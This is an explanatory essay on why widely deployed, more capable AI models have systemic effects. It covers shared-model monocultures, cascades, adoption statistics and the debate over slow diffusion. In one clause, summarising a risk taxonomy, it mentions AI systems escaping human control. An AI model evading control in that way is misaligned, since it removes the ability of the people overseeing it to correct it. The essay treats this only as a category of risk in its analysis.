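# Why the impact of more capable AI models becomes systemic: scale of deployment, benefits and harms

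## What does it mean to call an AI model's impact systemic?

Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes prose and code on request. Its developer, Anthropic, sells access to it, and other companies build products on top of it. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, calls the company "increasingly embedded in business operations" and reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, against $1.16 billion a year earlier. Suppose a hospital is using one version of Claude to summarise patients' notes while a bank uses it to screen loan applications, a software firm to write code and a school to mark essays. If that version tends to misread dates, all four have the same problem, which none of them caused.

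Many regulators and researchers argue that as AI models improve and spread, their effects, both good and bad, stop being local.

General-purpose models, such as Claude, are AI models that can do many different tasks competently and that companies can build into many products. A narrow tool is software, with or without AI, that serves one task or one kind of decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, gives chess programs and web search ranking as examples of narrow AI. A model's capability is what it can do, and how well, when somebody uses it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to measure, so EU law uses training compute as a rough stand-in. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted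 in FLOP (floating-point operations).

A provider is the company that develops a model and offers it to others. A model's reach is the number of people and organisations that use it, directly or through products that run on it. Definitions of both terms vary. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's science service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) count only people who send the model something and get a reply. They leave out people who merely read an AI-written article, since otherwise every internet user would fall within the reach of every major model. A drawback is that this also leaves out a patient whose doctor consulted the model. The study defines a provider more broadly, as any organisation that makes a model available, so Amazon, which offers access to Claude, would be one.

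### Large, correlated, cascading

An impact is systemic if it affects a whole sector, economy or society. Writers on AI tend to conflate three ways this can happen. The effect may be very large in total, it may reach many people or firms at once through a common cause, or it may start in one place and spread.

Aggregate harm is the sum of many separate harms, each of which may be small or rare. The total can be large simply because a model has many users, even if those users have no connection with one another and nothing spreads between them. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. With some 700 million weekly users, that is roughly 490,000 people. This figure measures how many vulnerable people talk to the chatbot in a week, and Bengio and colleagues find no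 clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness.

The other two meanings come from finance. *Systemic Risk*, a survey by De Bandt and Hartmann (2000) for the European Central Bank, starts from a narrow sense of the term, a "domino effect" in which trouble at one institution harms the next. In the strong case, the second institution fails even though it was solvent before the first one failed. The broad sense also includes severe shocks that hurt many institutions at once without spreading from one to another. In AI, the domino effect corresponds to a cascade, in which a failure in one organisation or system causes failures in others. The common shock corresponds to correlated failures, which tend to occur together because systems share a cause. A cascade occurs if a model goes offline, a bank that depends on it stops making payments, and a shop then cannot pay its suppliers.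 Failures are correlated if the same model misreads the same form at forty banks, even if those banks have never dealt with each other.

Contagion and common shocks are hard to tell apart after the event. De Bandt and Hartmann criticize many tests for contagion between banks for not controlling for economic conditions that might have caused them all to fail. The distinction matters to them because the remedies differ. An early emergency loan to one bank can stop contagion, while a shock to all banks calls for action on the whole market. Remedies should differ in a similar way for AI, because cutting the connection between two firms doesn't fix a flaw that both already have.

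The ESRB's *AI and systemic risk* (2025), from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over the stability of the EU's financial system, lists the conditions that make such events possible. Three of them travel well:

- Common exposure means that many institutions face the same specific risk.
- Interconnectedness means that institutions have links through which trouble at one can reach others.
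- Lack of substitutability means that a critical service has very few suppliers, as with the Visa and Mastercard networks, so that users cannot easily switch when one fails.

The committee also describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which many small institutions depend on a large one but not on each other. An AI provider and its customers are much like this, and the committee notes that thousands of companies use models from a very small number of providers.

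The analogy has limits, though. The committee's two remaining sources of risk are leverage and liquidity mismatch, which arises when a bank funds long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice. These cause much of the damage in a banking panic, but language models have no equivalent of a bank run. An argument that failures could cascade through AI therefore has to rest on operational links between organisations, not on the severity of the 2008 financial crisis.

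Finance experts would also hesitate to call a large sum of unconnected harms systemic. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) look for collective harm, which exceeds the sum of what individuals suffer, along with large scale, possible irreversibility and complexity that lets effects spread. Their example is false statements by chatbots. ChatGPT once wrongly connected a Norwegian man to child murder, which harmed him seriously, but Hacker and colleagues would not count this as systemic if such cases stay exceptional. If falsehoods become so common that people stop trusting their sources of information, including evidence in court, even those who never received a false answer are worse off. A very large sum of separate harms may still deserve public action, but for different reasons than the risk of a system collapsing.

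### The argument in five premises

Put as plainly as possible, the case that better models make for systemic impact runs as follows.

1. More capable models are useful for more tasks.
2. People and organisations therefore adopt them in more places, often from few providers.
3. The total effects, good and bad, grow with use.
4. When many users share a model, its failures coincide or spread.
5. Those who deploy a model do not bear all the harm, so their private decisions are not enough to contain it.

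Economists call the gap in premise 5 an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets people make sexual images of someone without consent, where the victim bears costs that are not included in the price of developing the product. Their work also supports premises 2 and 4. They write that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one model can reach every application that depends on it.

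Each premise can be false even if the others are true. A model may score higher on tests without becoming much more useful, since test scores predict real-world performance poorly. Adoption may stall or be split among many providers. Bengio and colleagues estimate adoption at above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Total harm can fall even as use rises if the model improves fast enough. For example, ten times the use at a twentieth of the error rate means half as many errors. A hospital and a bank that use the same model may check its work so differently that its mistakes rarely get past both at the same time.

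One possible objection to premise 5 is that the people who deploy a model would pay for the damage it causes. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns in its filing that autonomous AI systems could expose its customers, and the company itself, to liabilities that insurance may not cover. However, a firm can pay only as much as it has, and the victims bear the rest of the loss. The ESRB committee makes a similar point about banks, whose owners can lose no more than they invested and so take more risk than is good for society. Externalities can also be benefits, in which case private decisions lead to too little use of AI.

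Premises 3 to 5 are about use, not capability, so they would apply fully to a mediocre model if it ended up on every phone. The claim that *more capable* models have systemic effects therefore depends on premises 1 and 2 to connect capability with use, unless capability can cause systemic damage in some other way.

### Harms from reach and harms from capability

Röttger and colleagues distinguish harms that exist only because so many people use a model from harms that exist because a frontier model can do something dangerous.

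A model doesn't have to be advanced to have a systemic impact if it reaches many people, though the effect builds slowly. A chatbot influences what information its users see and how that information comes across. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever anyone asks. A single conversation hardly matters, but if one user in a thousand changes their mind (an invented number), a model with 50 million users has moved 50,000 people in the same direction. Fifty million conversations with friends and teachers would also contain plenty of bias, but much of it would cancel out. Röttger and colleagues also describe models that reinforce gender stereotypes in creative writing, lean towards American cultural norms, or mislead people about climate change.

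Harm from frontier capability may require only a single user, if a model can help that person carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Röttger and colleagues note that experts disagree about how probable and how severe such harms would be. They consider harms from reach milder but "almost certainly materialising right now". Harms from reach arise from ordinary use, whereas capability harms are more closely tied to deliberate misuse. The two also call for different tests. A test for a dangerous capability checks whether the model can do something at all, while a test for bias measures how its answers lean across thousands of everyday questions.

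The evidence for "almost certainly" is a plausible mechanism more than any measurement of public opinion. The first step of that mechanism has experimental support. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions, as well as their text, towards the model's suggestions. It is less clear whether such shifts last, or whether they add up across a country whose citizens use several chatbots with different leanings.

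Röttger and colleagues also hold that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. This seems right if reach means only the number of users. They explicitly leave out where people use a model, including hospitals, infrastructure and financial systems. A model with three hundred users has almost no reach on their measure, but if those users run power grids, an ordinary malfunction could be very serious, even without malice or frontier capability. Much of what premise 4 describes similarly falls between the two categories.

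### Two official meanings of one word

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to AI systems that escape human control. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment, and the two they discuss are disruption of the labour market and the loss of human autonomy, for example when people rely on AI tools until their own critical thinking weakens. Their glossary adds that systemic risks arise from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities".

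EU usage is wider, since the legal term includes large-scale dangers that come directly from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that helps a terrorist produce a pathogen is a central case of systemic risk in the EU, while Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use. Mass unemployment, however, is a systemic risk for Bengio and colleagues, but Röttger and colleagues, who work within the EU framework, exclude it because it would come from AI in general and not from any specific model.

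A bank supervisor might not recognise either list. Bengio and colleagues do discuss single points of failure, where faults in a shared model reach everyone who depends on it, but they include them among the challenges for risk management rather than in their section on systemic risks. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but it does harm when people cite evidence for one meaning in support of another. For example, even a forecast of severe job losses is not evidence that models fail together.

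### Four levels at which systemic risk can arise

Hacker and colleagues argue that even the EU definition is too narrow in one respect, because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. They point to image generators well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of others. They propose asking instead where in the arrangement of models, platforms and institutions a failure arises, and distinguish four levels.

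At the single-model level, many organisations depend on the same model or on very similar ones, which is called a monoculture, and a bias in the model appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. At the multi-model level, separate models fail in the same way at the same time, for example because their developers trained them on similar data. Trading firms whose models all react alike can make a volatile market worse. At the model-platform level, a large online service spreads what its built-in AI model produces. Hacker and colleagues cite Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, which generated large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent. At the model-institution level, AI becomes part of how a powerful body makes decisions. In predictive policing, software trained on biased records sends officers back to the neighbourhoods where they made arrests before,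 which reinforces the pattern of arrests.

The levels overlap, since Grok on X is also a single model with many users, so they work better as a list of places to look than as a strict classification. Correlated failure is the main concern at the single-model and multi-model levels, while the concern at the platform level is largely amplification. The policing example differs from the others because one police force using one narrow program can entrench discrimination across a city. Systemic harm therefore does not require a general-purpose model, and anyone who thinks generality makes such harm worse has to show how.

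## How does a general model differ from a narrow tool?

A hospital might use a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The program does nothing else. A general-purpose model that the hospital shares with a bank and a school differs from this program in five ways.

| | X-ray reader | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | One: estimate the chance of pneumonia from an image | Notes, loans, essays and whatever else users type |
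| Sectors sharing the same trained model | Healthcare | Healthcare, banking, education and others |
| Listing and testing uses in advance | Feasible | Feasible for each product, not for the model as a whole |
| Responsible regulator | The one for medical devices | A different one for each use |
| Effect of one update | New readings at every hospital that installs it | Possibly new behaviour in every sector |

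Most of the other differences follow from the range of tasks. The developer of the X-ray reader can collect ten thousand images with known diagnoses and count how often the program misses pneumonia or raises a false alarm. It can repeat the count by age, sex and make of scanner. The result may not hold at another hospital, but it is clear what the test measures. No comparable collection covers everything people might type into a general model.

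In the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) observe that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about that of a model others could adapt to any number of unforeseen products. Even the developer may not foresee what a general model can do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could take on a new task from a written description alone, an ability nobody had specifically trained it for or anticipated.

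The bank can still test its loan-screening product thoroughly and block every other use, which in effect makes the product a narrow tool. But the school cannot use those tests to judge how the model handles essays, and the provider cannot run everyone's tests.

Oversight is also divided by use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews X-ray software as a medical device, for a stated purpose. Neither it nor bank supervisors have reason to check how a general model grades essays, and the FDA has no reason to check how the model treats loan applicants. If the model misreads dates, the hospital records a clerical error, the bank gets a complaint, and a pupil loses marks for a correct answer about 1914, so each authority sees only an isolated mistake.

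General models and narrow tools can both change for many customers at once, so updates alone don't distinguish them. If a provider replaces the model behind its service, the hospital, the bank and the school can all find that it behaves differently the next morning, although providers often let business customers stay on an older version for a while. The maker of the X-ray reader can also push an update to all its customers. In July 2024, a faulty update to another narrow tool, CrowdStrike's security software, crashed millions of Windows computers.

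### Defects in the base model

The claim that products inherit the flaws of the model they are built on goes back to Bommasani and colleagues, who introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They considered "general-purpose model" but felt that it didn't convey that such a model is unfinished and that someone still has to turn it into a product. A company may do this by writing instructions for the model or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Either way, the model keeps most of what it learned from its original data, including the mistakes.

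Bommasani and colleagues see this as the latest step in a long process they call homogenization. From the 1990s, many AI applications came to share the same learning algorithms, and from about 2010 they also shared the same neural network designs. With foundation models, they share the trained model itself. By 2021, almost all leading language systems were derived from a handful of models such as BERT. Google's search engine, which had 4 billion users, used BERT as one of its signals.

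Companies accept sharing a base model because its improvements spread in the same way as its defects. Developers also have to reuse these models many times to recover the high cost of building them, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out.

"Inherit" is slightly misleading, though, because the products share only a chance of failing in the same way. The Stanford report bases its argument on how developers build these systems and does not count how many defects survive adaptation. A hospital that enters every date in one fixed format may never encounter the date fault, and fine-tuning may remove the fault from the bank's product or merely hide it.

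According to *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024), inherited flaws sometimes surface months or years after a model's release. The paper gives the example of a video-captioning model built from several open models. Many such models contain parts that were themselves derived from other models in complicated ways, and without good records a company may not know that a newly discovered flaw affects its model.

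A model's flaws spread to the systems built on it more reliably than its safeguards and fixes do. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), the original developer's safeguards may stop working once others fine-tune the model or combine it with another. If anyone can download the model, the developer also can't ensure that people who have copies adopt a fix. A single update can therefore correct a flaw everywhere when the provider runs the model on its own servers, but downloaded copies may keep the flaw.

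Developers of narrow tools also reuse existing models. *Computer Audition* (2024) describes how they often start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large image dataset, and fine-tune it for their own purpose. The imaginary X-ray reader may well have been built this way. The original network can already pick out edges and textures, but the developer still has to train it to recognise pneumonia. A general model can already summarise when it arrives, and the hospital may add no more than a page of instructions. As a result, far more of the final behaviour comes from the shared model.

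### Is a language model like the steam engine?

The economics paper *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) describes general-purpose technologies as ones that spread to most sectors, keep improving, and lead their users to make further inventions. The steam engine and the printing press are standard examples.

The term "general-purpose technology" applies to a whole technology rather than a single machine. Steam engines drove mills, ships and railways, but a cracked boiler in one mill did not damage the boilers in others. Some economists think that machine learning as a whole already qualifies, and that includes narrow tools such as the X-ray reader. If language models also qualify, that is evidence that they will spread widely and cause a good deal of change, but not that their users will fail together. That depends on how many users share one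 trained model.

Improvement is the easiest criterion to check. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that most use of Claude a year earlier was conversation, but sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks, which Claude can work on for hours by itself.

There are also plenty of further inventions. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) mentions Casetext, a legal research service, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. The economists also have in mind the new ways of working that organisations discover. These bring the big gains, but discovering them is costly and can take decades. The evidence on this criterion is promising but early.

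Eloundou and colleagues, three of the four of whom worked at OpenAI, tried to measure the potential for wide use. Their title, "GPTs are GPTs", plays on two meanings of the abbreviation: "general-purpose technology" and "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model behind ChatGPT. They took 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs, and asked whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half at the same quality. They classed a task as directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could do this, and put it in a separate category if it would take additional software built on top of the model. Human annotators and an early version of GPT-4 labelled the tasks separately.

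About 15% of tasks were directly exposed, and the share rose to between 47% and 56% with additional software. Eloundou and colleagues then gave half weight to tasks that need additional software. They estimated that around 80% of US workers were in occupations where at least 10% of tasks were exposed, and about 19% were in occupations where at least half were.

The 19% depends heavily on that half weight. By the human labels, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone, compared with up to 49% if the additional software counts in full. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs* shows the same gap for jobs, from roughly 1.8% to just over 46%. Most of the potential therefore depended on additional software that other people had built or still had to build.

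The lower figures are also less reliable than they look. The humans and GPT-4 agreed on about 81% of labels for direct exposure. But each marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed, often different ones, and two sets of random labels at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. For the broad measure, which includes the additional software, they agreed on 82% of labels, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so the larger estimate is more reliable.

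The annotators also knew more about language models than about the occupations. The main method ignored how important each task is to a job, so it rated barbers as fairly exposed. Most importantly, the figures describe what seemed technically feasible in 2023 and do not predict how fast people would adopt the technology, so in 2026 they are best treated as a historical estimate.

### What people use the models for

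Usage records show that people use Claude for a wide but uneven range of work. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) drew on a million conversations from one week in February. Across all its samples so far, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs. Anthropic matches the content of each conversation to the occupation that normally does such work, so this figure doesn't measure how many workers use Claude. It also doesn't account for how well Claude did the work. In its January edition, Anthropic reports that job coverage changes when success rates are included, though Claude was proficient in large parts of some jobs, such as data entry.

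Computing and mathematical tasks make up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, but computing and mathematical occupations account for only 4% of US employment. Tasks from transport, food service and construction appear much less often than their share of jobs would suggest. Use is even more concentrated among developers who connect their own software to Claude, where the ten most common tasks account for 33% of traffic, up from 28% in August 2025. Many customers apparently buy a general model and use it for a few narrow tasks.

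People use ChatGPT for many different tasks. According to Gizmodo's account of OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, while programming made up only 4.2% of all messages. Work's share of use had fallen from about 47% to 27% within a year. OpenAI's data can't be taken to represent AI use in general.

A newer OpenAI study, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), used ChatGPT to classify over 800,000 work-related messages from US users in eight occupation groups, including finance, law and marketing. Generic work such as writing emails and scheduling meetings accounted for 61.5% of the messages. Another 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned a different one. Among the non-generic messages, 43.5% concerned a different occupation. That share was 56% for legal staff and 77% for customer service staff.

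The sample is not representative of American workers, and Chin and Richmond could not see whether people used the answers or whether a specialist checked them. Still, both large shares are relevant to the comparison with narrow tools. If financial analysts, lawyers and salespeople all rely on the same model for emails and other generic work, a fault in how it writes emails affects all of them. And a salesperson who asks for a contract review may be unable to tell a good one from a bad one, whereas the X-ray reader is used in a building where many people can read X-rays themselves.

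### Two narrow tools with wide effects

US health systems use commercial programs to decide which patients with complex needs should get extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that affected millions of patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score because the program predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them and they looked healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that fixing this would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

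Organisations used tools of this type on more than 200 million people in the US, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Few chatbots have that many users. Obermeyer and colleagues call the program typical of an industry-wide approach, which makes the harm harder to blame on a shared model. A hospital that switched to a competitor might have bought the same flaw in different code, because the common problem was a bad choice of what to predict.

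The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was a cascade. US share indices, already down more than 4% that afternoon, dropped a further 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010).

The SEC and the CFTC, the two US regulators that investigated the May 6 flash crash, traced its trigger to a single trader who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how the trader left the sale to an algorithm, which sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

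This rule creates a feedback loop. Suppose (with invented numbers) that traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell rapidly, trade these contracts among themselves until volume has doubled. The algorithm now sells 18,000 a minute, even though no new long-term buyers have entered the market. Buyers became scarce first in the futures market and then in individual shares.

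Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, compared transaction records from the day of the crash and the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. It seems that no software had to malfunction. A crude selling rule interacted with other programs in a tightly connected market, and no general-purpose model was involved. Such models have since come into use in the same field. In Anthropic's March data, the share of automated workflows for watching markets and proposing investments at least doubled in three months.

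### Kind or degree

Compared with these cases, most of the five differences are a matter of degree. The health-risk program had enormous reach within one sector, and CrowdStrike's software did a single job but ran in hospitals, banks and airlines. A provider's power to update every copy at once depends on who runs the software, not on how general it is. The division among regulators is a real weakness, but legislators could change it without any change to the models. Inheritance also differs in degree, though the difference is large when a product consists of a general model and a page of instructions.

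A general-purpose model differs in kind from a narrow tool because anyone can give it a new task by describing it in plain language, with no further training. No list of its uses is ever complete. This does not create systemic harm by itself, but it makes shared flaws harder to find before they spread. The health-risk program produced one score, which Obermeyer and colleagues could compare with how sick the patients really were. To find a similar bias in a general model, somebody has to think of each use first and then make a separate comparison for it, across thousands of tasks such as assessing loans or essays.

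## Do more capable models reach more of the economy?

Anyone can give a general-purpose model a new task by describing it, but people keep delegating the task only if doing so saves them work. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a task takes an employee an hour, and checking the model's answer takes 15 minutes. If the answer is wrong, the employee does the task by hand. The task then takes the employee an average of 27 minutes with a model that gets one answer in five wrong, and 45 minutes with a model that is wrong half the time, so even the less accurate model saves 15 minutes.

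The result changes if the employee overlooks one error in ten and each overlooked error takes 100 hours to fix. Using the model with the 20% error rate then takes an average of almost two and a half hours per task, far more than doing the task by hand. Delegation saves time only once the error rate drops below about 7%. If an overlooked error took ten times as long to fix, the rate would have to drop below about 0.7%. Better models therefore open up tasks roughly in order of how serious a mistake would be, starting with the least serious. A fairly weak model was good enough for drafting emails, while approving loans may need a much better one.

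Falling prices also widen use, especially for work that a company would never have paid a person to do, such as reading every customer review. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price per token, the fragment of text by which providers bill, may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year for a given level of test performance. It also cites an estimate that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. This cost is closer to what a buyer cares about, since a model with cheap tokens may need a lot of them. Even at the slowest of these rates, a task that costs a dollar today would cost about three cents in three years.

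These estimates hold performance fixed, so they measure how quickly existing capabilities become cheaper. The best model at any given time can still be expensive.

The third mechanism is the shared interface. Narrow tools require people to choose, buy and learn another product for each new task, whereas somebody who already uses a chatbot for emails can immediately try it on a contract.

All this assumes that a more capable model is better at actual work, which test scores don't guarantee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the research group tried six models on its own work tasks in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch's capability index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But a research group's tasks are not very typical of the economy, and a model can be worth using long before it could replace an employee.

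### How many firms and people use AI?

Published adoption rates for firms range from 16% to 86%, mostly because they count different things.

In 2025, 20% of EU businesses used AI, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The figure covers enterprises with at least 10 employees and was up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). It also includes narrow tools. According to *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, on the EU's open-data portal data.europa.eu, about 12% of companies use AI to analyse written text, 10% to create images, video or audio, and 9% to generate text, speech or code. Only the last of these uses clearly points to language models, so the share of EU businesses using a general-purpose model could be well below 20%. But the figure may also miss employees who use a chatbot without telling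 anyone.

The rate in British finance is much higher. Adoption rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It reached 86% in a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's main financial regulators, published in October 2026 (Jakubowski, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, 2026). Foundation models made up only 17% of the uses firms reported in 2024, so most of the AI there was probably narrow too.

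The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* gives a much lower figure for the same industry. In a government survey from early 2025, only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% across the economy. Larger firms were more than twice as likely to use it as smaller ones. The government's figure includes real estate, whereas the regulators survey the firms they supervise. The regulators' sample may be more useful for judging systemic impact, since a fault at a large bank affects many more people than a fault at a small estate agent.

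*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent figure that includes American firms. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI, which is higher than the EU figure. The UK figure a year earlier was 16%, and fast growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who answers, how large the firms are and what people mean by "use".

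Individuals have also adopted the technology quickly. Across the EU, 32.7% of people told Eurostat that they had used generative AI in the previous three months. The share was 64% among those aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. About a fifth of people aged 25 to 64 used it for work. Business surveys cannot show how concentrated this use is, but Bengio and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, which suggests that a single product can account for a lot of it.

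Differences in model capability can't explain much of the variation in AI use within any one year, because firms across the EU can buy largely the same models. More than 60% of information and communication companies use AI, but generally fewer than 12% do in construction, transport and hospitality. In Cyprus, the overall rate is 9.27%. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, lists the main barriers as a lack of technical expertise, worries about data privacy and legal uncertainty. A more capable model might reduce the need for expertise, but it would not resolve the legal uncertainty.

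The trend over time fits the theory better. The share of EU businesses using AI rose only from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, then more than doubled over the next two years. ChatGPT had come out in late 2022. Better models probably contributed a good deal to this growth, but prices, publicity and the range of available products were also changing, and adoption rates alone can't separate these effects.

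### Using AI and depending on it

Most of the headline figures measure something much closer to whether firms have tried AI than whether they depend on it. A firm depends on AI if it would struggle to operate without it, or if it acts on the output with little checking. A firm that has only tried AI may be able to drop it without any noticeable effect.

More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI regularly, but they average only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In a Eurobarometer survey covered in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42% of small and medium-sized EU firms used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning digital systems that help to organise work and don't always involve AI. Most users described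 their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions.

The gap is widest in finance. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports further results from the British regulators' survey. About 80% of respondents have deployed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater forbid AI to make trading decisions on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they reported on themselves.

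Phoenix points out, however, that the banks already depend on AI, even though autonomous trading has not arrived. A trader who approves each purchase may still base the decision on risk figures that an AI system has calculated. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that the firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms say they understand these third-party systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's assurances that the systems are safe.

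Hours of use are an imperfect measure too, and an increasingly bad one, because an executive may spend a minute giving an agent a task that takes the agent all afternoon. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity available for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. This growth suggests that the amount of work people hand to AI may be growing much faster than the number of firms that have adopted it, although capacity isn't the same as use.

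### The argument that diffusion takes decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case that more capable models won't quickly reach more of the economy. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process from new methods to widespread use into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and for a disruptive technology it can require firms to reorganise and norms and laws to adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not produce a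 jump in their effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast.

Their evidence is strongest for fields where mistakes are dangerous or life-changing. In earlier work they collected about 50 applications used to make decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. They think safety is a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate every situation in which it might go wrong.

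Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, developed the tool. It seemed accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in the historical records this input partly revealed the answer. On a ward, the tool has to raise the alarm before the doctor has prescribed anything.

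Outside such fields, organisations are the bottleneck. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training people differently. Electrifying a factory without these changes saved little. Much of a firm's knowledge is unwritten, so each sector, and sometimes each firm, has to find out for itself how to use AI.

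Narayanan and Kapoor also discount the early adoption figures. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, while personal computers had reached 20% of people after three years. But that use of generative AI made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Computers were also expensive, whereas chatbots are cheap or free, so the difference in adoption is weak evidence of which technology changed people's work faster.

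They are similarly sceptical about benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and hardly tests the judgement needed to prepare a case. They argue that the easier a skill is to test, the less it has in common with what professionals do. This objection applies to both premise 1, that more capable models are useful for more tasks, and premise 2, that people therefore adopt them in more places.

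### AI inside software that people already use

Language models can become available quickly because they don't need new factories. They run on computers that offices already own, and a software company can add one to its word processor or accounting program with an update. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption depends on use rather than availability, and that people need time to change their habits and learn to avoid the risks even when a product is free.

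That answer works better for a chatbot, which does nothing until somebody types, than for AI inside other products. If the supplier of a bank's fraud-detection software adds a language model to it, the bank's staff may not have to change any habits, and the bank may never have decided to adopt the model. The Epic tool is an awkward example for the slow-diffusion argument, which explains why hospitals should have been slow to adopt it. The tool got into hospitals anyway, and its failures came to light there. It presumably helped that hospitals already used the supplier's software.

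The figures from 2026 partly support each side. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that diffusion would remain slow in high-consequence tasks, and banks that deploy agents but keep them away from trading decisions fit that prediction. But the two also expected the difficulty of testing to hold firms back, whereas four in five of the British financial firms rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances. About 34% of electricity and other utility companies in the EU use AI, a high rate for operators of critical infrastructure, but this figure is harder to interpret because it doesn't distinguish between a model that balances the grid and one that answers letters about bills.

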